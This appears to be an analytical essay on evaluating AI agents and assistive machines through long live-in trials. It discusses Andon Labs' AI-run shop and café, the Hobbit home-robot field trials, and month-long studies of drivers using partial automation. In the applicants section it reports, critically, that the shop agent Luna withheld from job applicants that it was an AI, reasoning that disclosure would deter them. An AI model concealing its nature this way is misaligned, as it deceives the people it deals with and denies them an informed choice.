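Customers at Andon Market order by picking up a wired telephone and talking to Luna. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division of Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy something at the shop, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash, a card or a payment app because nobody had authorised staff to do so.

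The two visitors then spent about two weeks trying to complete the purchase by email. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other, and some messages got no reply. The mugs arrived broken. Torous and Noorily concluded that capability is different from reliability.

A single purchase is weak evidence of how often sales went wrong, but this one is still useful because it involved outsiders who had walked in off the street. It also exposes a weakness in how the company had organised the shop. In an ordinary boutique, an assistant can ring up a mug while the manager is away, but here every sale depended on Luna, so an outage stopped sales.

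Claudius had also used payment links, but when a link fails, somebody has to notice and send another. A short test of checkout might have caught the first broken link, but to see the whole failure, an evaluator would have had to play a customer who kept writing for two weeks.

### A café with no stove and 120 eggs

Andon Café opened in mid-April, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona would have done very well in a trial that ended on opening day. It secured permits, designed a small menu and interviewed staff by phone, according to Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini*. It also posted the job advertisements, screened the CVs and made the offers on its own (Fortune, 2026).

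Running the café went worse. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*, drawing on an Associated Press report, lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits among Mona's orders. Mona also missed the deadlines for ordering bread and agreed to costs after a single email. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona had hired, said in an interview carried by Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that ordering "isn't really her strong suit". He built a "wall of shame" behind the counter to display the strangest deliveries.

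The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of two purchases by Mona, the café's AI manager. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Later, because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

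The eggs and tomatoes are errors of judgement that a laboratory could have found by giving a model the café's equipment list and menu and asking for a shopping list. The bread problem is different because bread has to be ordered repeatedly, by a fixed time, whether or not anyone mentions it. Setting up a café mostly involves one-off jobs, such as getting a permit, and each leaves an email trail showing its progress. The bread problem resembles the weakness Andon Labs saw in Luna and the mistakes about delivery times in Vending-Bench.

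### How the same order gets placed twice

An agent can also buy far too much without making a single purchase that looks foolish at the time. This can happen once an earlier order has dropped out of its context window. With gloves as the example, the process runs like this:

1. A barista writes that gloves are running low, and the agent orders some. The request, the order and the supplier's confirmation are all in its context window.
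2. Over the following days, new messages and emails fill the window. The oldest text drops out to make room, and the glove order goes with it.
3. Someone mentions gloves again, or the agent reaches them in a routine check of supplies.
4. The agent finds no glove order in the text it can see. That text would look exactly the same if nobody had ever ordered gloves, so the agent has no clue that anything is missing.
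5. It orders more. The first delivery is sitting in a cupboard where any barista can see it, but the agent knows about it only if somebody types in a count or sends a picture.

The cycle can start again each time older messages drop out of the context window, so a busy café would reach the problem sooner than a quiet one. Written notes help only if the agent records each order and checks the notes before placing the next. Luna's handbook shows that an agent can write notes and still fail to check them. A more reliable fix is an ordering tool that displays past purchases and current stock whenever the agent tries to buy something. The inventory and customer records in Project Vend's second phase did part of this.

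This kind of forgetting is consistent with the weak link Vending-Bench found between an agent's memory filling up and its sales stopping. An agent that forgets its purchases can keep selling coffee for months while wasting money on gloves, and a measure based on when sales stop would miss that waste. Agents in the simulation could also look up their stock with a tool, which made forgetting less harmful.

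Evaluators can test for repeat orders without waiting weeks. They could fill a model's context with several days of café messages, make sure the original glove order is no longer in it, and then have a simulated barista mention gloves.

### A new model in the same café

Andon Labs later moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Too much else changed at the same time to credit the new model with the difference in the café's accounts before and after the switch.

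GPT-5.5 inherited Gemini's stock. If the staff use 60 gloves a day, 3,000 gloves last 50 days, so GPT-5.5 could buy none for seven weeks and look thriftier than Gemini just because of the leftover supply. It also took over a business that already had suppliers and permits, so it did not have to do the setup work that Gemini had done well. By then the baristas, who had built a wall of shame, had learned what kinds of mistake to expect and were likely to question a strange order before it went out.

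Customers changed too. Spring brought a wave of news coverage, and interest in an AI café is likely to fade as the novelty wears off. A change in sales after the switch to GPT-5.5 might therefore reflect fading interest, better weather or a popular new sandwich rather than the new model. Andon Labs could have accounted for some of this by comparing sales with a second café that kept Gemini over the same weeks, but it had only one café.

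Andon Labs could compare the two models more fairly with a replay, giving both the same week of messages, stock levels and supplier emails and comparing the orders they propose without placing them. This would isolate the model's effect on purchasing decisions. It could not show how either model's decisions would affect later events, such as a barista giving up on reporting shortages, so it would complement the live trial.

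### Applicants and staff

Luna advertised its jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed people by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that putting this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Saporiti reports in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Luna was just as reticent with suppliers.

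That explanation deserves more attention than the toilet covers. Luna considered disclosure and decided against it because people might not apply if they knew, but that possibility is a good reason to tell them. Luna made the decision at the very start of the trial, so a laboratory could look for the same behaviour by asking models to write job advertisements and take calls from simulated applicants.

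Those who got jobs had much better protection. Andon Labs, not Luna, is their legal employer, and it guarantees their pay and full legal rights. In its launch post, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "for now". The dismissal was consistent with that wording because people reviewed Luna's recommendation, but the same people had prompted Luna to make it. Rejected applicants had none of these protections, and some may still not know that an AI interviewed them.

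Luna watches the shop and its staff through security cameras, but this seems to have felt like little supervision. An employee who had worked there part-time from the start told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was not unsettled by the dismissal of his former colleague, whom he described as unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that the shop was not making money. This is only one employee's account, and he still worked for the company that runs the experiment when he gave it.

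In Stockholm, the complaint was about too much contact. Mona messaged the baristas at all hours, ignoring what Pulse calls their "right to disconnect" outside working time. An agent doesn't keep working hours, so it may message staff whenever a task comes up unless its instructions or tools hold messages until morning. Staff may find late messages funny in the first week and tiring by the tenth, and a researcher who interviewed them only once would miss that change.

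### Sales, losses and publicity

Neither business has a published profit. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put the café's sales in May at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of its original budget left. By a later count, Mona had paid suppliers about $15,000, two-thirds more than the café's $9,000 in sales, not counting wages. Some of that money bought opening stock that will last a long time, so the gap is wider than the café's normal running loss.

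Figures for Andon Market are less certain. The television discussion on NBC Palm Springs mentioned losses of roughly $62,000 by early August but gave no accounts to support the number. An SFGate reporter visited in September, and the headline on Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful for sale that was losing money quickly. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the shop's screen, which lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2 and displays an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21.

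If that figure is the money left from the original $100,000, the shop has used up about $74,000 in eight months, an average of about $9,200 a month. The monthly loss now would be smaller, because fitting out the shop was a one-off cost. But the figure could also be total sales or something else. As with the café, the change of model means that comparing Andon Market's December results with its April results doesn't measure how much a better model adds.

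A common objection is that these are not ordinary businesses, because people come to see the AI. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, argues that a proper trial would keep the AI manager secret from customers and even from most employees. Andon Labs instead publicizes it. Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and advertises its appearance on the front page of The New York Times. In Stockholm, Mona lost money on an event for exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing its owner. Petersson gives a different purpose that also requires an audience. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson says the aim is to make the public think about AI employers while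 people can still shape what happens.

Secrecy would produce cleaner sales figures, but it would require hiding from employees who their manager is, and Luna's job interviews were already too secretive about this. It would be easier to ask customers at the till how they had heard of the shop and to report sales to passers-by separately.

The objection applies strongly to the sales figures, which curiosity has probably inflated, at least in the first weeks. It applies much less to the failures in running the shop and café. Luna would have lost the rota and neglected the handbook whoever the customers were, and a café full of regulars would still have run out of bread. The extra sales also make the losses look smaller than they would be in an ordinary shop, since an unknown boutique with the same stock and manager would presumably have sold even less.

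## Robots in private homes and care homes

A home robot has a harder physical job than a shop agent. It has to fit through doorways and find its owner, and usually nobody nearby can repair it. Researchers have mostly tested such robots in laboratories, or with a member of the project in the room. Hobbit is a useful exception because researchers tested one version in a laboratory and placed a later version in people's homes for three weeks at a time.

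A European research project built Hobbit to help older people avoid falls and to call for help if they fell. It is a wheeled robot about as tall as a seated person, with one arm, a touchscreen and a head with a depth camera, which measures how far away things are. It can pick objects up from the floor, give reminders, play music and lead exercises. The trials date from 2013 and 2015, so the technology is dated, but few later trials have published such detailed records.

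### An afternoon with the first Hobbit

In spring 2013, 49 people aged 70 to 88 in Austria, Greece and Sweden tried the first version of the robot in a mock living room. Sessions lasted two and a half hours on average, including the questionnaires (Körtner, Schmid and colleagues, 2014, *Meeting Requirements of Older Users*). Participants sat in a chair with written instructions and worked through five tasks. They called the robot from the next room, had it pick something up, taught it to recognise an object, sent it to fetch one, and talked to it after a project member pretended to fall. A technician stayed in the background to steer the robot by remote control and make sure it worked properly.

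People liked the robot. About 92% found it easy to use, 57% were in favour of having a robot at home for a longer period, and 49% thought it rather or very helpful for the home. They also found it slow and were confused when teaching it an object. Many spoke to it as they would to a person, and it often failed to understand them, but voice was still the most popular way to give commands.

Körtner and colleagues report how easy people found the tasks, but not how often the robot completed them. They warn that the ratings may be too favorable, because older people tend to praise a prototype in front of its developers and to blame themselves when it fails. They call for long trials in real homes.

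### Three weeks in 18 homes

Two years later, the team had rebuilt Hobbit so that it could drive itself. The doctoral dissertation *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes how five of these robots were placed with 18 people aged 75 to 90 who lived alone, for about three weeks in each home. Participants could use the robot whenever and however they liked.

The team chose homes that suited the robot, turning down those with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets. In the homes it accepted, it took up carpets, moved furniture out of narrow spaces and laid ramps over thresholds. Even so, the buildings caused problems. Vincze and Bajones, in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, report Swedish doorways only 70 cm wide for a robot 56 cm wide, and say that studies in laboratories and care facilities don't deal with such problems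 at all. Ordinary homes with free-roaming pets and fixed carpets would presumably have caused more problems.

Bajones combined the robots' logs with users' phone calls and staff checks to judge, for each day, whether each function worked. The table totals his counts for the 268 days the robots were in use. It leaves out the set-up days and another 75 days when the robots were switched off.

| Function | Days it worked fully | Days it worked partly | Days it didn't work |
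|---|---|---|---|
| Playing audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
| Driving to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency call | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Learning a new object | 28 | 211 | 29 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |
| Fetching a learned object | 0 | 105 | 164 |

(The counts for fetching come to 269 days, so one of them must be slightly off.)

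Picking things up from the floor was one of Hobbit's main purposes, and it worked fully on 5% of days. The published percentages are higher. Bajones gives 23% for the first part of the trial and 20% for the second, but he counts a day when a function worked partly as half a working day. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016) write in *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* that picking up worked without difficulties on 18% of 372 days, which doesn't match the day counts.

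Command logs from the Hobbit robot show that users told it to pick something up 592 times, and that 543 of those attempts ended in a cancellation. One user in Austria made 272 of the 592 attempts. The software also recorded a cancellation whenever someone started a new command before the old one had finished, so not every cancellation was a failure. The logs don't show whether the robot grasped anything, so the attempts that weren't cancelled may have failed too.

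Driving went much better. Vincze and colleagues give a success rate of over 98%, while the table shows that driving to a chosen place worked fully on only 68% of days. Both figures can be right, because the logs contain about 5,700 commands to come, go somewhere or recharge, or roughly 21 for each day of use. If 98% of trips succeed, the chance that all 21 do is 0.98^21, or about 65%. This calculation is rough, since people cancelled many of the trips, but it shows how a robot that completes almost every trip can still fail at least once on about a third of days.

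Hobbit failed to pick up objects so often that one day in each home would have exposed most of the failures. The team had already tried the robot for two weeks in a Viennese home in September 2014, and kept running laboratory tests until the main trial began. The team probably learned more from using 18 homes than from spending three weeks in each, because every home had its own floors, lighting and objects.

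### Two false alarms a day

Hobbit started 555 emergency calls on its own, and users started another 94, but none of the homes had a real emergency. The robot therefore raised about two false alarms per day of use. The number of false alarms per day is one of the measures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want evaluators to report. Some of Hobbit's false alarms came from its fall detector. Others came from its exercise programme, because it mistook people's exercises for its emergency gesture, crossed hands.

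Fall detectors need to be tested both in the laboratory and in homes. In the laboratory test, someone staged a fall, Hobbit responded, and 86% of participants found its emergency dialogue rather or very calming. A staged fall can show whether a robot misses an accident, but a short session leaves little time for false alarms to occur. The home trial counted false alarms, but no one fell, so it could not show whether Hobbit would have detected a real fall.

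Hobbit also mistook people reaching for its touchscreen for people making the "come closer" gesture. As a result, the logs seemed to show that gestures were the most popular way to control it, but in interviews almost everyone said they mainly used the touchscreen and the call buttons. The team later reproduced the fault in its laboratory, so it could have been found there earlier, but nobody had thought to look for it. The team suggested a simple fix, which is to have the robot wait up to a fifth of a second after a nearby gesture in case a touch follows.

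### What people thought after living with it

Participants filled in a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots before the trial, on day 11, at the end and a week later. Their attitudes got worse on one of its three scales, which concerns emotions in dealing with robots. The median score on that scale rose from 9 before the trial to 10.5 on day 11 and 11 after the robot had left (15 is the most negative possible). Ten of 16 people became more negative and two became more positive. Vincze and colleagues describe the general attitude as positive and unchanged, which fits the other two scales better than this one.

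*Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults*, the project's main paper, by Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, also covers 16 of the 18 households, because data were incomplete for the other two. Even if the two participants with missing data had come to like robots more, ten of the 18 would still have become more negative about them.

Most of the change had happened by day 11, so a two-week trial would have been long enough to detect it, but a single afternoon would not. The later results are harder to interpret because on day 11 the researchers switched every robot from a plain "device" manner to a "companion" manner, in which it used the person's name and offered to return favours. Because everyone got the switch at the same point, the researchers can't separate its effect from that of ten more days with the robot. They could have started half the participants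 with the companion manner to help distinguish the two. Bajones found no sign that the switch affected the ratings, but he suspects that the breakdowns drew people's attention away from it.

Before the trial, participants somewhat expected Hobbit to be like a friend or a pet, but by day 11 they somewhat disagreed that it was. In the laboratory, about half had thought the robot would be helpful at home. After three weeks of living with it, nobody felt it had helped with anything they would have struggled to do alone, and all said it did not make them feel safer. *Social service robots to support independent living* (Pripfl, Körtner and colleagues, 2016), which covers seven of the households, reports that people saw Hobbit more as a toy than as a support. One participant called it interesting and amusing, "but I don't want to live with him forever".

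Vincze and colleagues say users still valued the robot's pick-up function most, although only one of the 18 said it worked well and nine said it worked badly. Laboratory participants had also rated picking things up from the floor as the most important kind of pick-up. A survey of which functions people want will therefore produce much the same results whether or not the robot can perform them.

Only one participant ended the trial early. Vincze and Bajones explain that the robot had twice left its charging station for no apparent reason, after which the user no longer felt safe. An engineer in a laboratory would treat this as a small technical fault, but it is much more alarming to someone who lives alone and doesn't know what the robot will do next.

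The usage figures also need caution. Many participants felt they had to try the robot every day because they had agreed to take part, much like the guilty Roomba owners in the study by Sung and colleagues. The longer a trial ran, the less likely the team was to recover usable logs, so the record is weakest for the later weeks that long trials are meant to capture.

### Seven women and a gripper

*Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) followed the seven Swedish participants, all women aged 76 to 90, more closely, using diaries and long visits. The study helps explain why people stopped using parts of the robot, but it is not independent evidence that the robot failed, because the women belong to the same 18 households.

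During one visit, a woman put her glasses case on the floor and asked the robot Hobbit to pick it up. She had to stand about two metres away and point. The robot announced that it had found the object, moved to a better position, and then said it couldn't detect anything. She moved the case to where it seemed to be looking, waited a minute, and sent it back to its charger. Then she picked up the case with a hand-held gripper.

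Most of the women already owned such a gripper, so even a Hobbit that worked would have had to improve on a cheap tool that takes seconds to use. The laboratory had no gripper, so the robot had no competition there. Similarly, laboratory participants had praised the idea of combining radio, games and the internet in one machine, but at home the women mostly used their own televisions and computers.

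Most of the women said that reminders and patrols (Hobbit's regular rounds to check on its user) worked only once in a while. The logs showed that they often pressed the "rest" button to send the robot back to its charger. The designers had meant that button for when the user went out or to bed, to prevent false emergency alarms. So some of the bad days for reminders in the table may reflect a badly labelled button rather than faulty software. A supervised session would probably miss this, because a user might press the button in the morning and not miss a reminder until the afternoon.

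The women used Hobbit more when they had visitors. They liked to show it off, and one said it made it easier to invite friends. The command count includes these demonstrations, even when the user didn't need the robot's help. The women also tended to see themselves as testing it for other, frailer people. For both reasons, use during a trial is a poor guide to whether someone would want to own the robot.

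Frennert and colleagues recommend running a trial for at least two months to get past the novelty effect. But they see no point in running a faulty robot for that long, because participants just keep reporting the same faults. They would fix problems during the trial, which is better for the participants and for the robot's development but, as with the changing setup in Project Vend, makes the results harder to compare. A dated record of every change would partly solve this.

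### Seventy robots for six months

Three weeks may also be the wrong time to end a study and ask users for their opinions. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, put 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and questioned the users six times. The users' opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. De Graaf and colleagues connect the rise with the mere-exposure effect, in which people like a thing more as it becomes familiar.

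Suppose the average rating out of five is 4.0 on the first day, 3.0 after a month and 3.8 after six months. A trial that stops after a month will show a clear decline, and readers will probably expect it to continue. A trial that collects ratings only on the first and last days will show almost no change. To see the dip, researchers need to measure several times and continue past the lowest point, without knowing beforehand when it will come.

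The Hobbit participants might also have warmed to their robot if it had stayed, but familiarity seems unlikely to make up for a robot that can't pick anything up. *Off Script* (Michaelis, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2023) cites a six-month home study of another robot, Vector, in which people had become attached to it by the second week but then lost that attachment.

The average rating can also rise later in a study when nobody has changed their mind. If 50 of 70 households rate the robot 4 throughout, and the other 20 rate it 2 and drop out after two months, the average then rises from 3.4 to 4.0.

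Michaelis and colleagues also mention a six-month deployment in which some users rejected the robot or stopped using it, so dropout is a practical concern. To account for it, researchers should compare the same households at every point and report separately what the households that left thought when they did so. They should also interview people who give up, since those people know most about why a robot fails. In *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022) let older people keep robots for between one month and a year, and list guilt and unmet expectations among the factors that affected whether people used them.

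Trials of large mobile robots have rarely lasted long enough for any of this to matter. *Robot Companion for Domestic Health Assistance* (Gross, 2015) describes Max, a robot for older people living alone. According to Vincze and Bajones, Max stayed with users for up to three days, with set tasks for each day. In a later study, Gross (2019) left companion robots in 20 households in the German city of Erfurt for a week each, with no supervisor present. This was an advance on the earlier trial, but a week is still less time than the Hobbit participants had before their first follow-up questionnaire.

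Repeated laboratory visits can catch some slow changes more cheaply than live-in pilots. For *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping* (2015), Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues brought 12 people back to a research house over eight weeks. Participants found a task in which a robot gave reminders more frustrating in the later weeks.

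### Care homes and the work robots make

Supporters of robots in care homes often claim that they improve residents' well-being and make care more efficient. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review, checks the evidence for both claims. For Nao, a small humanoid robot, it found three studies. Two looked at whether people accepted the robot and found mostly positive effects. The third linked Nao to better emotional well-being and fewer symptoms of depression. The review found no data on whether Nao made care more efficient.

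A robot creates work as well as saving it, because someone has to clean it, charge it, move it out of the way and respond to its alerts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that a care-home robot must not block evacuation routes and needs surfaces that staff can wipe down. They warn that staff may switch off a technically working system if its alerts add to their workload.

At Hobbit's false-alarm rate, ten residents with a robot each would get about 20 false alarms a day. If each alarm took a member of staff five minutes to check, staff would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on them. A study that measured only the residents' mood would miss this extra work.

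Measuring the benefit to residents takes more than a single before-and-after comparison. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a 32-week study of the companion robot Kabochan among people with dementia in long-term care. The researchers observed residents for eight weeks without the robot, introduced it for eight weeks, took it away for eight, and brought it back for the last eight.

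If symptoms ease each time the robot arrives and return when it leaves, a change of season or staff is an unlikely explanation. Bringing the robot back also helps control for novelty, because residents have already seen it. But the study did not specify how many robots it used, how they behaved or what participants thought of them, so another care home would find the study hard to repeat. The design also can't separate the robot's effect from that of the extra attention that comes with it. Separating the two would require giving some residents the same attention with an ordinary soft toy.

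### People behind the robot

A robot can also look more capable than it is because a person is controlling it. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator controls some or all of the robot's behaviour while the participant treats it as autonomous. Vincze and Bajones say most of the papers at a leading 2017 conference on human-robot interaction were based on such studies.

Working this way lets researchers find out whether people would want a function before anyone spends years building it. But the ratings are for a robot with a skilled human operator, who can see the chair leg that the robot's sensors miss and can understand a mumbled request. If the product later goes on sale without the operator, those ratings no longer apply.

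The human help behind a robot is sometimes visible. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* mentions a communication robot that gave people reminders and lowered their stress, but it relied on video calls and needed caregivers to operate it. Some of the benefit may well have come from talking to a caregiver.

Remote control explains less of the difference between Hobbit's two trials than one might expect. In the laboratory, the technician mostly took over the driving, which the later Hobbit did well on its own. The robot already picked up objects autonomously in the laboratory. The two trials also used different versions of the robot, so comparing them cannot isolate the technician's contribution.

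The home trial needed plenty of human help, all of which would mean service calls for a customer who bought such a robot. Setting up a robot and introducing its functions took two to four days per home, and participants could phone a contact at any hour. When someone moved the furniture, Hobbit could lose track of its own location, and a team member had to reset its position. Users couldn't turn it off themselves, because the team had to recalibrate the cameras and the arm after a restart.

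Trials should count human interventions as well as completed tasks. Suppose a robot finishes 95 of 100 chores, but a remote operator took over during 40 of those 95. Without the operator, it would have finished between 55 and 95, depending on how many of the 40 it could have done alone. Reporting only the 95 hides this uncertainty, as well as the privacy concern that the operator may have seen inside someone's home.

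### Trials of newer robots

Hobbit's worst problem in conversation was that it didn't understand people who spoke to it normally. Robots that run on language models should have far less trouble with this, but long trials of them are still scarce. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and called the research largely exploratory, with widely varying set-ups and measures. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (2025) says that field studies with older adults are still rare. *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, also from 2025, demonstrated a robot to participants in a simulated home so that they could picture living with one. This is a good way to collect ideas, but Hobbit's participants had also pictured living with a robot, and their expectations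 changed within 11 days.

Better conversation may also raise expectations that a robot can't meet. Frennert and colleagues found that because Hobbit had a human voice, the women wanted to talk with it rather than give it commands, and they were disappointed when it couldn't reply properly. A robot that talks fluently could lead people to expect it to handle objects equally well. A language model doesn't help a robot cross a doorstep, and only a trial in people's homes would show how they react when a robot that talks well can't pick up their glasses.

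The four-week trial by Michaelis and colleagues is a good model for such work, although the researchers wrote the robot's comments in advance. Sixteen families with children aged 10 to 12 took home a small robot that listened to the child read and commented on the book. A camera on the robot recorded every session, with the families' consent. In some comments, the robot told children they were like the scientists in the story. Three children described these comments in interviews as encouraging or nice, but the videos often showed children brushing them off or seeming to disagree. Interviews alone would have given the wrong impression, and so might a log of only how long each child read.

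The analysis covers only six of the 16 families. Michaelis and colleagues chose them because they kept reading throughout the four weeks and did more things the designers hadn't planned. This selection suits a search for unexpected behaviour, but it can't show how many families would keep using the robot.

Makers of household robots often publish videos of successful chores, but the videos don't show how many attempts came before, whether a person was controlling the robot, or whether it could do the same chore the next day in another kitchen. Bajones's table from 2015, which counts 14 good days out of 268, is more useful to a buyer than such videos. A maker with robots in customers' homes could produce the same table from its logs and add a column for days when a remote operator stepped in.

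## Drivers who use partial automation for a month

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other cars, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The industry calls this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The driver remains responsible for everything, including noticing the system's errors.

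The Hobbit trials mostly exposed faults in the robot. In the car trials, what changed most over the weeks was the driver.

### What simulator and track tests measure

In a typical simulator test, a volunteer sits in a car that is driving itself, often while doing some other task. The car signals the driver to take over at a moment the researcher has chosen. The researcher measures how quickly the driver responds, how hard they brake or steer, and how close they come to hitting something. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a review of 129 takeover studies, which found that response times depend on urgency, the type of signal and what else the driver is doing. In another study it cites, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

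In real Level 2 driving, drivers often get no signal that they need to take over. *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standardised takeover test and includes a version adapted for Level 2, notes that the system may fail to detect an object or switch off without warning, and the driver has to notice. A short session can show whether a driver who expects a test can notice such failures, but not whether the same driver will still be watching the road in the fourth week.

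It makes sense for short tests to use drivers who are new to the system, because they all start from the same point and bring no habits from their own cars. Experienced users have also been hard to find, since only about 4% of registered US vehicles in 2022 had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. But the results describe only people's first hours with the system. *Steering through Time* (2026) adds that single sessions miss differences in the state people arrive in, and cites a simulator study in which drivers who were already stressed reacted worse to hazards.

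### Ten drivers and a borrowed Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, reported the best-known longer trial in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

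The volunteers were Boston-area commuters who drove at least 30 minutes on highways each way, five days a week. A researcher trained each volunteer for about 90 minutes, including a drive, and then told them to use the car as they would their own. The study counts as a live-in pilot because they could use the automation whenever they liked.

Cameras recorded every trip. Reagan and colleagues counted a driver as disengaged if they had both hands off the wheel or were handling a phone or the car's controls and screens. They compared the first two weeks with the last two, so the study doesn't show how the first day differed from the last.

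In its 2020 press release *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, IIHS originally reported that drivers became more than twice as likely to disengage from driving while using Pilot Assist, and were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS then found errors in the video coding and had all the Volvo footage recoded, which raised the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times. It also dropped ten drivers of a Range Rover because their data had not gone through the same checks.

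The correction describes the figure of 17 as a change since the start of the trial, but it is probably still a comparison with manual driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten drivers, found that the odds of hands-off driving in the last two weeks were 17 times as high as during manual driving and just under 10 times as high as in the first two weeks of Pilot Assist.

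Either way, these numbers come from very little driving. The analysis kept only highway driving above 25 mph with usable video, which left a combined one hour of Pilot Assist use from all ten drivers in the last two weeks. Their hands were off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 17 is about 3 to 88.

### Nineteen more drivers

*Rinse and repeat* added 19 drivers. Volvo's dealers had updated the cars' software during routine servicing, without the researchers asking, so Reagan and colleagues grouped the drivers by software version. Group A was the original ten drivers. Group B drove after an update that seemed to keep the steering active in more places, and group C drove after a second update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent.

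The table shows how much of the time drivers were doing something with their eyes and hands other than driving, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, 0.6 |
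| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were distracted about half as often with partial automation as without it, but this result reversed in the second two weeks. A two-week trial of these groups would have suggested that partial automation makes drivers more attentive. Group C was heavily distracted from the start, which looks like evidence that the problem can appear without weeks of use.

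But group C also used the system far more. Its drivers averaged two hours of recorded Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, whereas drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes over the whole month. If people relax after a certain number of hours with the system, group C could have gone through the same change in its first few days, and comparing two-week periods would not show it. It would then be better to measure the onset of this failure in hours of use than in days. Reagan and colleagues could check this by plotting distraction against each driver's accumulated hours with Pilot Assist.

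The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have let group C relax sooner. But group C differed in other ways too. Its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while that of groups A and B emphasised its limits, and the researchers had changed the recruitment rules to require a minimum weekly highway mileage.

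Part of the rise in groups A and B may be due to a change in who was using the system. Some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously, decided against it and stopped, so the later figures come more from drivers who liked it. Dropout causes the same problem in home robot studies.

Drivers may also have got used to the cameras. In groups A and C, distraction rose during manual driving as well, which suggests that people were more careful at first because they were being watched. In group A, though, it rose much more with Pilot Assist than without, so getting used to the cameras is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

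### Learning when the warning comes

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), also an IIHS and MIT study, examined how drivers responded to Autopilot's attention reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the usual sequence was:

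1. The screen showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light, with no sound.
2. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded.
3. After about three more seconds on average, further tones followed. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

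Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel slightly or turning a dial on it, and they sometimes nudged the wheel with a knee. Someone who knows the sequence can therefore take both hands off, wait for the blue light, nudge the wheel and let go again.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. The rates below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers.

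| Week | Reminders that stopped at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
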